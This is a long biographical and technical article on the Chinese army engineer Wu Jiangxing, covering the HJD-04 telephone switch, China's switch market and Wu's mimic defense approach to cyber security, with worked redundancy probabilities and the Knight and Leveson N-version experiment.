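# Wu Jiangxing: from army telephone switches to mimic defense and AI security

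## Army training, posts and the Zhengzhou research centre

Wu Jiangxing (邬江兴, born in September 1953) is a Chinese army engineer who directs a national research centre for digital switching in Zhengzhou. He led the team behind the HJD-04, a large computer-controlled telephone exchange from 1991. He matters to AI security because he originated mimic defense, which protects a computer system by running several differently built versions of it and comparing their outputs, and because he now argues that attackers' use of AI makes built-in protection necessary.

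Most of what is on record about Wu's early life comes from Wu himself, through reporters who plainly admire him. The fullest account is Zhang's *科技创新，弯道超车不如换道冲锋* (roughly, "better to charge down a new lane than to overtake on the bend"), a long profile published in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News in June 2024. Zhang met Wu in an office at Fudan University, used pictures that Wu supplied, and called him a "grassroots" academician, meaning one with no famous university and no years abroad in his background. Zhang, Zou and Xie (2011), a different Zhang, covered Wu's team for the Zhengzhou Evening News on the twentieth anniversary of the telephone switch. Two of the three are credited as "correspondents", the label Chinese newspapers give to outside contributors, who often work for the organisation in the story. The other main source is the Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Wu Jiangxing* (2023),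 a conference speaker's biography.

None of these sources is a record from the time, but they agree on Wu's main posts where they overlap. The years for his enlistment, early computer work, graduation, appointment to the research centre, army rank and election as an academician all come from a timeline that Zhang printed with the Shanghai profile.

### From tunnels to computers

Wu joined the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in 1969, at 16, and the army made him a tunnel engineer, which Zhang describes as the hardest and most tiring job there was. At 17, his superiors picked him for a technical post as a data-entry operator. The computer ran on vacuum tubes and was as big as a building. Operators could glimpse the machine room only when they handed in their paper tape.

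The computer also broke down almost every day, faster than the repairmen could fix it. Wu knew some electronics from a radio club he had joined when he was just starting secondary school. The other members were all several years ahead of him, but he assembled a five-tube radio within a week. He began to repair the computer, learning as he went, and from then on he did both jobs.

He lacked schooling, so he borrowed textbooks and studied in private. Someone caught him with a book called *Mathematics* hidden under his political reading and reported him, and the army sent him to a farm to grow vegetables and feed pigs. Zhang gives no year, but the episode fits the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), when such private study could count as a political fault. His father, a general and Red Army veteran, wrote to tell him to keep going with whatever he was sure of.

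Wu then got his real secondary education by post. He wrote, through a friend of his sister's, to Zhou Feng, the head of Yuyuan Middle School in Shanghai, who agreed to teach him six years' worth of mathematics and physics. They wrote to each other every day, with Wu sending questions and exercises and Zhou returning corrections, but did not meet for a long time. Wu's letters went free as soldiers' mail, while Zhou paid for a stamp each day. Wu told Zhang that he would not have become a general or an academician without those letters.

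Zhang's profile is inconsistent about what Wu did in 1970. Its timeline lists him as working that year on China's first computer made with integrated circuits (chips that each hold many components) and leading the group that debugged its memory. The main text describes him as a boy of 16 or 17 who typed data into a vacuum-tube machine and had not yet learned secondary-school mathematics. It is hard to believe that he was leading a debugging group then. More likely, he first worked with computers, or joined that project, in 1970 and led the group some years later.

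Zhang's account of the DP300 has a similar problem. The DP300 was a planned supercomputer that was to perform 500 million operations a second when Chinese machines managed about 100 million. Zhang writes that Wu joined its design at 20, which would be 1973 or 1974, but also that its cancellation led directly to his next assignment, the telephone switch, in the 1980s. Either the project lasted a decade or, as seems more likely, the age is wrong. Zhang also says in one place that Wu took part in the design and in another that he directed it. His role matters because he later based the HJD-04 on the DP300 design.

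He graduated from the PLA's engineering technology institute in 1982, when he was 28 or 29. Zhang calls him a "worker-peasant-soldier student", a term for people admitted to Chinese universities on the recommendation of their work units instead of by examination. This practice ended after 1976, so a 1982 graduate would have taken unusually long to finish his degree. Perhaps Wu studied twice, or perhaps Zhang uses the term loosely for a soldier who went to university. Either way, Wu had been around computers for more than ten years before he had a degree, and he came to telephone engineering from outside the field.

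### The research centre and the army university

In 1993, two years after the HJD-04, Wu became director of the National Digital Switching System Engineering and Technological R&D Center (NDSC). A telephone switch connects one line to another, and a digital switch does this by turning speech into numbers and moving the numbers. According to Zhang and colleagues in Zhengzhou, the team began as a university teaching section of about a dozen people, and by 2011 it had more than a hundred and was also working on mobile networks, broadband and chip design.

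The Information Engineering University in Zhengzhou belongs to the PLA. It was called the PLA Information Engineering Institute until 1999, when it absorbed the PLA's surveying and mapping institute and took its present form. Zhang and colleagues describe Wu in December 1991 as president of the university and an academician, but those are his titles from 2011. He held neither in 1991, and the university did not yet have that name. Outside China the university has a reputation for research on information warfare. *How China's military–civil fusion policy ties into its push for world-class universities*, an article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), goes further and describes it as known for offensive cyber activity.

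The formal relationship between NDSC and the university is less clear. Zhang and colleagues credit everything to the team at the army university and never name NDSC. The English-language biography from the Greater Bay Area Science Forum introduces Wu as president of NDSC but omits the university, the army and his rank, so a foreign delegate who read it would take him for a civilian. Both bodies are in Zhengzhou and claim the same line of work, and Wu headed both for some years, up to 2013. This suggests that NDSC is the national title of a group that grew up inside the army university. Neither account covers formal matters such as who funds the centre or whether its staff hold military rank.

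Joske (2018), in *Picking flowers, making honey*, a report for ASPI, identified the "Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute" as a cover name that researchers from the Information Engineering University use to hide their connection with the military. They have used "Zhengzhou Institute of Surveying and Mapping" in much the same way, dropping "PLA" from the name of the institute that the university absorbed. Either name under the title of a paper on network security therefore suggests an army author.

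Joske was writing about a much larger movement of scientists. ASPI counts more than 2,500 whom the PLA sent to train and work at universities abroad between 2007 and 2017, some under civilian cover. The report's title comes from an article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, which compared such trips to gathering flowers abroad and making the honey at home. CNN's *Chinese army scientists exploiting Western universities, report says* (2018) describes ASPI as non-partisan and partly funded by the government of Australia, which has its own interest in the matter. Wu was president of the university for part of that decade, but the count covers the whole PLA and is not evidence about anything he did himself.

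### Rank, advisory posts and prizes

The army made Wu a major general in 2001. His rank was a technical one, in the PLA's separate system for engineers, doctors and scientists, who hold general's rank without commanding troops. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him a member in 2003. Members hold the title "academician" for life, and it is the highest academic honour in Chinese engineering. The Zhengzhou reporters were already using the title in 2011, which is consistent with the 2003 date but does not confirm it.

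By then he was also advising the state on research spending, chiefly through the 863 Program. The name refers to March 1986, when four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, to warn that the country would fall behind unless it responded to the high-technology programmes of the United States and Europe. Deng approved their proposal within days. The programme concentrated money on a few fields, including information technology, and relied on expert panels to choose directions and judge projects. It ran until 2016, when the government merged it into a single national research programme.

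Wu sat on two of those panels. The forum biography lists him as vice chairman of the programme's expert group on communication technology from the Ninth Five-Year Plan to the Tenth (some time between 1996 and 2005) and, without giving dates, as vice chairman of its expert group on information technology. Zhang writes that Wu also headed two 863 projects, a high-performance broadband network called 3TNet and the computer design from which mimic defense grew. The forum biography gives him a smaller role in 3TNet, as vice chairman during the Eleventh Five-Year Plan (2006 to 2010). Neither Zhang nor the forum explains how the programme kept Wu's role as an adviser separate from his role as an applicant.

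He also directed the commission that evaluated a major national project in mobile communications, and he was director and chief engineer of the expert commission for NGB, China's next-generation broadcasting network. In January 2010 the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to speed up the merger of the telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, and Zhang and colleagues report that Wu became head of the national expert group for the merger.

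From 1997 to 2009 he also worked on technical affairs for China at the APEC Business Advisory Council, through which business people advise the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. This was an unusual role for a serving officer, and he was a general for the last eight of those years. His honours include an award for ten years' outstanding service as a representative there. In 2023 the forum also listed him as vice chairman of the China APEC Business Council.

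The forum credits Wu with three first prizes in the National Science and Technology Progress Award (1999, 2009 and 2013), four second prizes (2001, 2003, 2008 and a year misprinted as "2105", presumably 2015), and the award's version for research teams. Zhang also counts four second prizes. These state awards for applied work go to projects with many contributors, so they are better evidence of how the government valued the Zhengzhou group than of what Wu did personally. The forum does not specify which project won each prize. Zhang also lists the achievement prize of the Ho Leung Ho Lee Foundation, a private Hong Kong foundation that rewards individual scientists.

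Wu's presidency of the Information Engineering University ended in 2013, the year he turned 60. He objected to the word "retired", saying he had only been relieved of a post and still meant to prove himself as a professor. That September his team finished the prototype of its mimic computer.

Part of his work then moved to Shanghai. Fudan University founded an Institute for Big Data on 8 October 2015, together with a School of Data Science, according to its *Schools & Departments A-Z* (2019). Wu was head of the institute by June 2022, when the university's newspaper gave him that title in a report on a security lecture, but it is uncertain when he took up the post. Zhang's profile lists him in the same post two years later.

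He was still director of NDSC in Zhengzhou in October 2026, thirty-three years after his appointment, according to East Money's *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界* (2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese financial news service Cailianshe. The report covers his speech at a security conference in Beijing, where he said that autonomous attacks driven by AI were overtaking human experts at both finding flaws and planning how to exploit them. He argued that defences that wait for an attack before responding could not cope, and that engineers would have to build security into digital systems from design through manufacture.

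## The HJD-04 telephone switch and the broadband networks that followed

When Wu moved from computers to telephones in the 1980s, China was buying nearly all its modern exchanges from abroad. Chinese factories made electromechanical exchanges, and in some places operators still connected calls by hand. China had 0.3 telephones per 100 people in 1980, according to Tan (2003) in *Telecommunications, Technology and China's Modernization*. Later in the decade, according to Zhang, a line cost 5,000 yuan and took a year to get.

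The Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications ran the network and owned many of the factories that supplied it. *Building China's High-Tech Telecom Equipment Industry* (Smith-Gillespie, 2001) describes the ministry's plan as importing switches, setting up joint ventures with foreign makers, and doing research at home, all at the same time. The first imported digital switch, an F-150 from the Japanese company Fujitsu, went to Fujian province at the end of 1982. Shanghai Bell, a joint venture with a Belgian company, began producing the System-12 (or S-1240) switch in 1985. Other foreign makers followed, and Zhang counts eight systems from seven countries.

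Domestic research was slower to pay off, though it began before Wu. Liu and Dalum (2008), in *Path-following or Leapfrogging in Catching-up*, report that a ministry institute developed a digital switch, the DS-2000, in 1986 but failed to commercialise it. The company that became ZTE had a licence for its own digital switch in 1990. The HJD-04 was the first large digital switch that Chinese engineers designed, though some accounts wrongly call it the first of any size.

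### A computer that handles calls

Wu came to the job straight after the DP300 supercomputer project collapsed. He told Zhang that he hardly ate for a week when it ended. His new orders were to develop a large telephone switch. After thinking for seven days and nights, he asked himself why it had to be a switch, and whether he could build a computer that made telephone calls instead. He started from the DP300 design and joked that he was trying out an ox-cleaver on a chicken.

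The idea was sensible. The DP300 was a distributed computer, which divided its work among many processors. An exchange handles thousands of largely independent calls, so they are easy to divide in the same way. Wu also wanted software, rather than special circuits, to determine what the machine did.

Liu and Dalum, however, write that Wu had years of experience with the F-150, and that his team combined its centralised control with the distributed control of System-12 and recent advances in computer design. The result had up to 32 identical modules, each able to work independently. Both accounts may be true, since Wu could have known the foreign machines well and still started from a computer. But Zhang's account, which comes from Wu himself, suggests that Wu owed less to other people's switches than Liu and Dalum's does.

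To specialists, the most unusual part of the HJD-04 was the network that connects one line to another. A digital exchange measures the signal on each line 8,000 times a second and sends the measurements from many lines over one wire in turn. Each line has a fixed place, called a time slot, in a cycle that repeats every 125 millionths of a second.

Suppose one caller has slot 3 and the other has slot 17. For them to talk, the number that arrives in slot 3 has to leave in slot 17, and vice versa. A time switch does this by storing the numbers in memory in the order they arrive and reading them out in a different order, so that the contents of cell 3 go out in slot 17 and the contents of cell 17 go out in slot 3. To connect a different pair of callers, the control computer changes only the reading order.

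If 30,000 lines were all in use, 240 million numbers would arrive every second and as many would have to leave, far too many for a single memory chip of the time to handle. Engineers therefore usually gave each group of lines its own time switch and joined the groups through a "space switch", which moves a number from one wire to another without changing its slot. A call then passes through three stages, time-space-time, and the control computer has to find a slot that is free across the whole middle stage. If there is none, the call fails even though both telephones are free.

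*Switching systems and switching software development in China* (Chen, Yan and Li, 1993) compared the HJD-04 with another Chinese design, the DS-30. Both served 30,000 lines. The DS-30 used the three stages, while the HJD-04 had a single time switch. A 1991 official description called the HJD-04 a "fully connected distributed T-type network", with T presumably for time. This suggests that Wu's team got around the speed limit by dividing the work among many memories and linking them all.

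The two machines also differed greatly in how many call attempts they could handle in the busiest hour of the day. The DS-30 could handle 300,000 and the HJD-04 could handle 2 million, or about 83 and 556 a second. This capacity depends on the control computers, which have to process every attempt even if the number is engaged. The HJD-04's capacity was more than a town needed. With 30,000 lines, it allowed 67 attempts per line in that hour, or about one every 54 seconds, while the DS-30 already allowed ten per line. Distributed control alone can't explain the difference, since the DS-30 also shared its load among many processors. The HJD-04's simpler network may have helped, because its computers didn't have to search for a free path.

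### The announcement and the later legend

The army's General Staff and the posts ministry presented the switch together at a press conference in December 1991. People's Daily reported it on 15 December, and the Joint Publications Research Service, a US government translation service, summarised the article in *Science & Technology China* (1992). The summary is the closest thing to a neutral record from the time, although the article was official publicity. Several figures differ between the summary and later profiles, and among the profiles themselves.

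People's Daily reported that the switch took three years and four months to develop, compared with seven or eight years for such a product abroad. Zhang, writing in 2024, gives just over two years, but the earlier People's Daily report is the better guide. The two accounts probably count from different starting points. Smith-Gillespie dates the partnership behind the switch to 1988, which fits the longer development time, while Liu and Dalum date the ministry's contract with the army institute to 1989, which fits the shorter one.

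The size of the team is less certain. Zhang puts it at nearly 200 people, while Zhang and colleagues count about a dozen in the original teaching section. The group still had fewer than 200 people twenty years later, so most of the 200 must have come from outside it, presumably from the partners' factories and offices.

The reported capacities are consistent. People's Daily gave 60,000 "equivalent lines", which it explained as a city exchange of 30,000 to 40,000 lines or a 16,000-line exchange that connects other exchanges. Chen and colleagues' figure of 30,000 is at the bottom of the range for a city exchange.

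Zhang also writes that Wu spent 6 million yuan to do what had taken foreign companies several hundred million dollars and thousands of people. That figure may be right for the design work, but design was a small part of the total cost. *Flying dragon heralds auspicious climate* (Wang and Sun, 1995), a trade article on the company that later sold the switch, puts state funding for its production and quality at 500 million yuan, more than eighty times as much.

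The 1991 announcement named two developers, the army's institute and the posts ministry's industrial corporation. The JPRS summary mentions no individual engineer. The corporation was useful because it knew what the telephone network needed and was the Chinese partner in Shanghai Bell. Smith-Gillespie adds a third developer, the ministry's telephone equipment factory in Luoyang, which had been making electromechanical switches. Within the army team, Zhang and colleagues printed a photograph of Wu with Lu Guoying and Luo Xingguo and called all three the creators of the machine. Zhang's profile, thirteen years later, leaves out Lu, Luo and the corporation and presents the switch as Wu's work alone.

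### Three partners and nine factories

The HJD-04 went on sale in 1992 at half the price per line of existing switches, according to Liu and Dalum. The ministry approved it for the public network in September 1993. Most buyers were counties, towns and villages that could not afford the joint ventures' products and that the joint ventures had largely ignored. The HJD-04 was the country's highest-capacity switch, but because it was built from identical modules, it could also be made small enough for a village.

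Xiaobai Shen, who studied the project while it was under way, divides its history into a phase of collaboration and a phase of conflict. In the first, army researchers started the project, then brought in a manufacturer and the body that bought equipment for the network. In the second, the three partners fell out over profits and over who should have the large market that lay ahead (Shen 1999, *HJD-04*). Their interests had differed from the start. The army institute had the design, but it needed the others to make and sell the machine.

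Government policy added to the trouble. Officials wanted the research results to spread, so a number of small factories took up the design, with little thought for efficient scale or national demand. They undercut one another until hardly any were making money. In March 1995 the government combined nine of these manufacturers and several research institutes into one company, Great Dragon Telecommunications (Julong in Chinese).

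*Effective Strategies to Catch Up in the Era of Globalization* (Gao, 2011) describes Great Dragon as a joint venture between the ministry's corporation and NDSC, the centre Wu directed. It also calls NDSC the army university's own centre, which supports the view that the two were one group under two names. The quarrels continued after Great Dragon was formed. Liu and Dalum mention a dispute over intellectual property between the company and the army institute, but do not say how it ended.

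Sales figures for the switch vary by a factor of two. Smith-Gillespie repeats a claim that Great Dragon had sold 17 million lines by 1998, or 17% of all the lines installed in China. The same thesis reproduces market research that gives Great Dragon 8.2 million lines out of 135 million, or 6%. Even 17 million lines would have been only 13% of that total. Liu and Dalum's figure of a 14% share in 1998 makes sense as a share of new sales, since the market research shows Great Dragon shipping 3 million of that year's 24 million lines. Great Dragon probably supplied about one in eight new lines in 1998.

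### The foreign makers stayed

Tan's figures for the switches in public exchanges do not match Zhang's claim that the foreign companies withdrew from the market because they could not compete with the "cabbage prices" of the purely Chinese HJD-04.

| Share of the market | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imports | 100% | 89% | 54% | 5% | 0% |
| Joint ventures | 0% | 11% | 36% | 63% | 57% |
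| Chinese suppliers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 32% | 43% |

Imports did vanish, but the foreign companies had moved production into China. Their joint ventures gained more market share than Chinese suppliers did between 1992 and 1997, and still had over half the market in 2000. In Smith-Gillespie's data for 1998, seven foreign groups shipped 58% of new lines. Alcatel, which by then owned the Belgian side of Shanghai Bell, shipped the most, and Siemens shipped over five times as many lines as in 1997. Lucent had opened its joint venture in Qingdao in 1993, when the HJD-04 was already on sale.

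The HJD-04, an early and cheap Chinese switch, helped Chinese manufacturers end foreign companies' dominance of the market. But Great Dragon accounted for less than a third of what the four leading Chinese companies shipped in 1998.

The description of the HJD-04 as "purely Chinese" also needs qualifying. Shen's Edinburgh thesis, *Technology transfer and the acquisition of technological capabilities*, describes the switch as combining selected imported components with local expertise. The thesis's other case is System-12, a complete foreign technology that the Chinese side acquired. Shen's *System-12* (1999) attributes that transfer to the central government's wish to build up its own skills.

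Scholars and the press differ mainly on how much the HJD-04 project owed to Shanghai Bell. Liu and Dalum summarize Mu and Lee (2005), *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*, as arguing that China traded access to its market for technology, and that knowledge then spread from Shanghai Bell to the HJD-04 partners and to Huawei. Knowledge could spread this way because Shanghai Bell trained many engineers, its maintenance centres circulated information about System-12, and Chinese staff did 80% of the work of adapting the software to local customers.

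Liu and Dalum accept that such knowledge mattered but doubt that the official bargain did much. Foreign partners often dominated the joint ventures' boards and withheld the key technology, and the state-owned firms had little reason to pursue it. They think the opening came because foreign switches suited big cities but cost too much for anywhere else. They class the HJD-04 as "path-following", meaning China went through the same stages as the leaders but more cheaply, but Shan and Jolly class China's digital switches as "leapfrogging", or skipping a stage.

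The HJD-04's single time switch was a real departure, and even Liu and Dalum call the design radically new, but foreign firms had been selling the same kind of product in China for ten years. The ministry's corporation was involved in both the HJD-04 and Shanghai Bell projects, so some borrowing from Shanghai Bell is very likely. That involvement does not show which ideas were borrowed, and the DP300 remains a plausible source for the rest.

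### What became of Great Dragon

Great Dragon led the Chinese makers at first. Its revenue peaked at 5 billion yuan in 1997, according to Gao. Revenue then fell even as shipments rose by over a million lines in 1998, which falling prices would explain.

Its competitors were also getting better. Huawei, a private company that the former army officer Ren Zhengfei set up in 1988, received licences for its own digital switches in 1994 and 1995. ZTE received one for a new model in 1995. Like Great Dragon, both started by selling to the rural customers whom foreign firms neglected. Huawei and Great Dragon each shipped about 1.8 million lines in 1996. Huawei shipped 4.4 million in 1998.

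Gao interviewed managers at these companies between 2002 and 2010 and attributes the difference more to service than to technology. Great Dragon was used to getting orders through its government connections and never learned to look after customers. Huawei worked hard at this. When part of the network in Heilongjiang province failed in 2000, Huawei's engineers arrived within a day, traced the fault to another company's equipment and stayed to help repair it. Connections helped Huawei too. It formed joint ventures with provincial telephone authorities, which were then its customers and, in effect, its regulators. In Sichuan, its revenue rose from 40 million yuan to 500 million in the first year of such a venture.

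Some operators began to replace Great Dragon's switches with Huawei's and ZTE's in 1998. By 2001 Great Dragon was fourth among the big Chinese makers. Former employees interviewed by Smith-Gillespie blamed waste and a very complicated management structure for its decline. Such a structure was unsurprising, since the company was a merger of nine factories under owners who had already fallen out. A restructuring split Great Dragon into several firms in 2002, and Gao found none of them active in the market by 2011.

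### The core router and 3TNet

Wu's team had meanwhile moved on to data networks. In 2004 it completed a core router, a large machine that directs traffic along the main routes of the internet. Smith-Gillespie had found Chinese companies making core routers in 2001, but Zhang and colleagues call this one the first in China with entirely Chinese intellectual property, including the main chips.

The router was developed during a period of heavy state spending on networks. Wu Hequan's *Review on Telecom High Technology R&D Progress of China* (2004) lists a new-generation information network among three main lines of communications research in the 863 Program for 2001 to 2005. Wu Jiangxing's broadband project under the same programme, 3TNet, was named for transmission, switching and applications at terabit scale, or trillions of bits a second. It was meant to carry telephone, television and internet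 on a single network. More than 30 organisations took part, including Tsinghua University and China Telecom. Households in the Yangtze delta began to use the network in September 2005.

High-definition television was the hard part because nobody knew whether the internet could carry it to a mass audience. Wu's design relied partly on multicast, in which the network sends one copy of a channel and routers duplicate it only where the paths to viewers divide.

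The test Wu described to Zhang took place during the 2006 World Cup. He watched from a control centre as 50,000 viewers joined the channel within half an hour and the score for picture quality fell from 5 to 4.7 and then 4.6. He regarded 4.5 as the lowest acceptable score. Another 70,000 viewers then joined at once, and the score stayed at 4.6. This is roughly what multicast should achieve, because a new viewer adds little traffic where a neighbour is already watching.

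Zhang calls it the world's first large-scale test of high-definition television over the internet and says the team's approach has since become a world standard, but does not name the standard. The scores were subjective ratings, and Zhang does not explain who gave them or how. They are good evidence that the network handled the test that evening, but they do little to show that it was a world first.

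## From the mimic computer to mimic defense

Wu returned to computer design while his team was still working on broadband. He led an 863 Program project to develop a new architecture for high-efficiency computers. According to Zhang, the project ran for nearly six years. An expert panel accepted the results in Shanghai on 21 September 2013 (Wang Chun, Science and Technology Daily, 2013). The science ministry and the Shanghai government backed the project, which was based at a local company, Hongshen Information Technology. The team called its prototype a mimic computer, after the mimic octopus, which changes its shape and movements to pass for other sea animals.

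### Saving energy by changing structure

An ordinary processor has fixed circuits and does everything by following instructions. For each small operation, it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, moves the numbers into place and stores the result. The arithmetic itself may use only a small part of the energy.

A circuit laid out for a single task avoids most of this overhead. Suppose the task is to multiply a thousand pairs of numbers and add up the products, a common step in image processing. A general processor works through several instructions for every pair. A dedicated circuit can have a row of multipliers that feed straight into adders, with no instructions. But it can do nothing else. Reconfigurable chips, on sale since the 1980s, offer a compromise, because software can rewire them into a different circuit for each job.

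Wu applied this idea to a whole computer. According to Wang, the machine monitored its temperature, its power use, how busy its parts were and what the application was doing, then put together a structure to suit those conditions.

Wang reported that the mimic computer was from ten-odd to over a hundred times as efficient as a conventional high-performance computer in "typical applications", but did not name the applications, the computer used for comparison or the people who did the measuring. Chen noted in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese military scientists develop secret, octopus-mimicking computer* that nobody had revealed exactly how the machine worked. Gains of this size are believable for jobs that suit a dedicated circuit, but much less likely for programs that branch often or spend most of their time waiting for data. The wide range suggests that the result depended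 heavily on the task, so the figures are a poor guide to how much electricity a working supercomputer would save.

### The octopus and the older ideas

Press accounts disagree about whether Wu's idea for computing or for security came first. Xinhua (2016), the state news agency, traces both ideas to a video of an octopus that Wu saw in 2008. It reports that he first thought of a network defence that could disguise itself, and that mimic computing grew out of that. Lu and Yang (2016), writing the same week, report that the octopus inspired the computer and that the security research built on it. Zhang also puts the computer first, but writes that an unnamed foreign article gave Wu the idea for security.

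Wang's report is the earliest of these and already mentions "mimic security", which would protect a computer by changing the environment that viruses and Trojan horses live in. So whatever inspired the idea, Wu's team had it by the time they finished the prototype. Changing the environment was already a familiar idea by then. *Mimic Defense Technology* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2016), a paper Wu co-wrote, says the United States government had promoted it as "moving target defense" in a 2011 research plan.

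Mimic defense also needs several versions of a system and a way to compare them. Wu writes that in 2013 he recognised the principle he needed in "dissimilar redundancy", a reliability technique from the 1970s in which differently designed units do the same job. The Airbus A310, for example, had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, running on different microprocessors. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

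Security researchers had borrowed from reliability engineering too. From the 1980s they worked on "intrusion tolerance", which keeps a system running after an attacker has broken into part of it. Some of these systems already voted on outputs. Luo and colleagues blame the field's decline after about twenty years mainly on the cost of running so many copies. The main parts of mimic defense therefore all had precedents, although Zhang's profile presents it as a wholly original Chinese technology. Wu's contribution was to combine these parts and to let disagreements between versions trigger the changes. In July 2014 he set out mimic computing and mimic security together in *Meaning and Vision of Mimic Computing and Mimic Security Defense*.

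### Why Wu does not try to find every flaw

Wu (2022), in *Cyberspace Endogenous Safety and Security*, argues that most security threats need both an outside attacker and an internal flaw. Conventional defences try to recognise the attacker or repair the flaw, which requires somebody to know about the attack or the flaw first.

*Problems and solutions regarding generalized functional safety in cyberspace* (2022) gives his reasons for thinking this can never be enough. People make mistakes in complex designs, and no available method can check all the hardware and software of a complex system for flaws or hidden backdoors. No country or company can make every component itself, so inspecting suppliers will not keep all backdoors out. A patch or an added security product is more code, with flaws of its own.

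This argument is strong when applied to large systems. Engineers can prove small programs correct, but a car or a telephone network contains millions of lines of code from many suppliers. A secure system therefore has to tolerate some flaws that nobody knows about, though this does not show that any particular design can tolerate all of them.

### How dynamic heterogeneous redundancy works

Wu's design for tolerating flaws is dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR). Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *An Input-Aware Mimic Defense Theory and its Practice*, divide it into five parts: an input agent, a pool of versions, a scheduler, the versions currently online and an arbiter. Suppose a website has a pool of six servers with different processors, operating systems and web software, and three of them are online. The system then works as follows:

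1. The input agent copies each request to all three online servers. If the request contains an attack, all three receive it.
2. Each server works out its answer separately.
3. The arbiter compares the answers. If at least two match, the website sends that answer to the user.
4. If one server disagrees, the scheduler can take it offline, clean or rebuild it, and put another from the pool in its place.
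5. If no two answers match, the arbiter can change its voting rule, or the scheduler can keep replacing servers until enough of them agree.

An attack might exploit a flaw in one server's operating system to make that server return a list of passwords. The other two servers return the ordinary web page, so the arbiter discards the list. This requires no prior knowledge of the attack or the flaw, and the arbiter would also discard a wrong output caused by a failing memory chip. This is why Wu regards DHR as a single answer to both accidents and attacks.

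The changes over time are meant to hinder repeated attacks. Six servers can form 20 groups of three, so an attack prepared against one group may not work on the next. The scheduler can also make a change on an outside command, even when all the answers match. This is useful because the arbiter checks only outputs, so an intruder who leaves a server's answers unchanged will go unnoticed until a swap or a cleaning removes the intrusion.

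Wu also says that DHR does not stop someone who guesses a password, steals a security certificate or exploits a serious flaw in the communication protocol. Correctly working versions would all accept the same stolen credentials.

### What voting does to the odds

Suppose an attack has a 0.1 probability of compromising each of three versions, and the versions fail independently. The attacker needs to compromise at least two. The probability of compromising exactly two is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.027, and the probability of compromising all three is 0.001. The total is 0.028, a little over a quarter of the risk with one version.

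Now add a 0.05 probability that the attack hits a common-mode flaw, one that all the versions share. The system then fails either through the common flaw or, in the other 95% of cases, because at least two versions fall separately. That gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 0.077. More versions help less and less:

| Versions online | Probability of a compromised majority, independent failures only | With an added 0.05 chance of a common-mode flaw |
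|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.058 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.053 |

No number of versions can bring the second column of probabilities below 0.05.

In these figures, a compromised majority counts as a failure even if its members give different wrong answers. In that case the arbiter would find no agreement, so the attacker could interrupt the service but not control its output. To control it, the attacker has to make at least two versions give the same wrong answer.

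Wu calls the flaws that DHR deals with "unknown unknowns", meaning flaws that defenders do not know to look for. He argues that comparing versions turns them into "known unknowns", with a probability that engineers can calculate and control. In the example, the arbiter can block an attack through an undiscovered flaw, provided that most versions do not share it. But calculating the probability requires both the 0.1 and the 0.05, and engineers cannot directly measure the 0.05, which is the chance that an undiscovered flaw is common to all the versions. They therefore have no reliable figure for how many unknown unknowns DHR can defend against.

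### Do different versions fail independently?

Wu starts from what he calls the "relative truth axiom". He argues that when people do the same task independently, it is very rare for most of them to make exactly the same mistake in the same place at the same time. He assumes that each person usually succeeds and that they do not collude.

Software engineers had relied on much the same assumption since 1978, when the idea of N-version programming first appeared (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The best-known test of the assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

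Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The experimenters then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99% confidence level.

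Many of the shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, two of them can be on the same side of the third or on opposite sides. The student with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others. Students at different universities made the same errors, so recruiting different people was not enough to prevent them.

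Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that better development methods would have removed most of these faults. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which figures existed. A group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, had reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson with programs developed by a method much closer to the one the critics recommended.

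Voting can still help despite both results. In the 1986 experiment, single versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs and groups of three on an average of 0.004%, roughly 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

The experiment is a fairly close test of Wu's axiom, although DHR can vary processors and operating systems as well as programs, which should remove some shared flaws. But Knight and Leveson used random inputs, while an attacker looks for the few inputs that defeat several versions at once, so shared flaws are more dangerous than their frequency in random tests suggests.

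### Wu's answer on shared flaws

Wu's 2022 paper does not cite Knight and Leveson, but it addresses common-mode flaws. He accepts that versions different enough to rule them out would cost a great deal to design and maintain. He instead allows some shared flaws and relies on changing the versions. If an attack compromises two of three servers, the third server's output still differs, which triggers further replacements, so a successful attack should not last long.

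He also argues that such attacks are difficult to carry out because the versions do not run exactly in sync and may have different defences. One may sit behind a firewall while another runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area for suspect programs. The attacker has to get past each set of defences and still produce matching outputs at the right moment.

This is a reasonable answer for flaws that only some versions share, but it has gaps. When two compromised servers agree, a simple majority rule marks the uncompromised one as faulty and replaces it first. A short breach may also be long enough to steal a file or send a false command. Luo and colleagues warn that moving target defense can give attackers more targets as the system changes, and the same can happen with DHR. If each new group of three independently had the 0.028 risk from the example, the same attack would have a probability of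 about 0.25 of succeeding at least once against ten groups.

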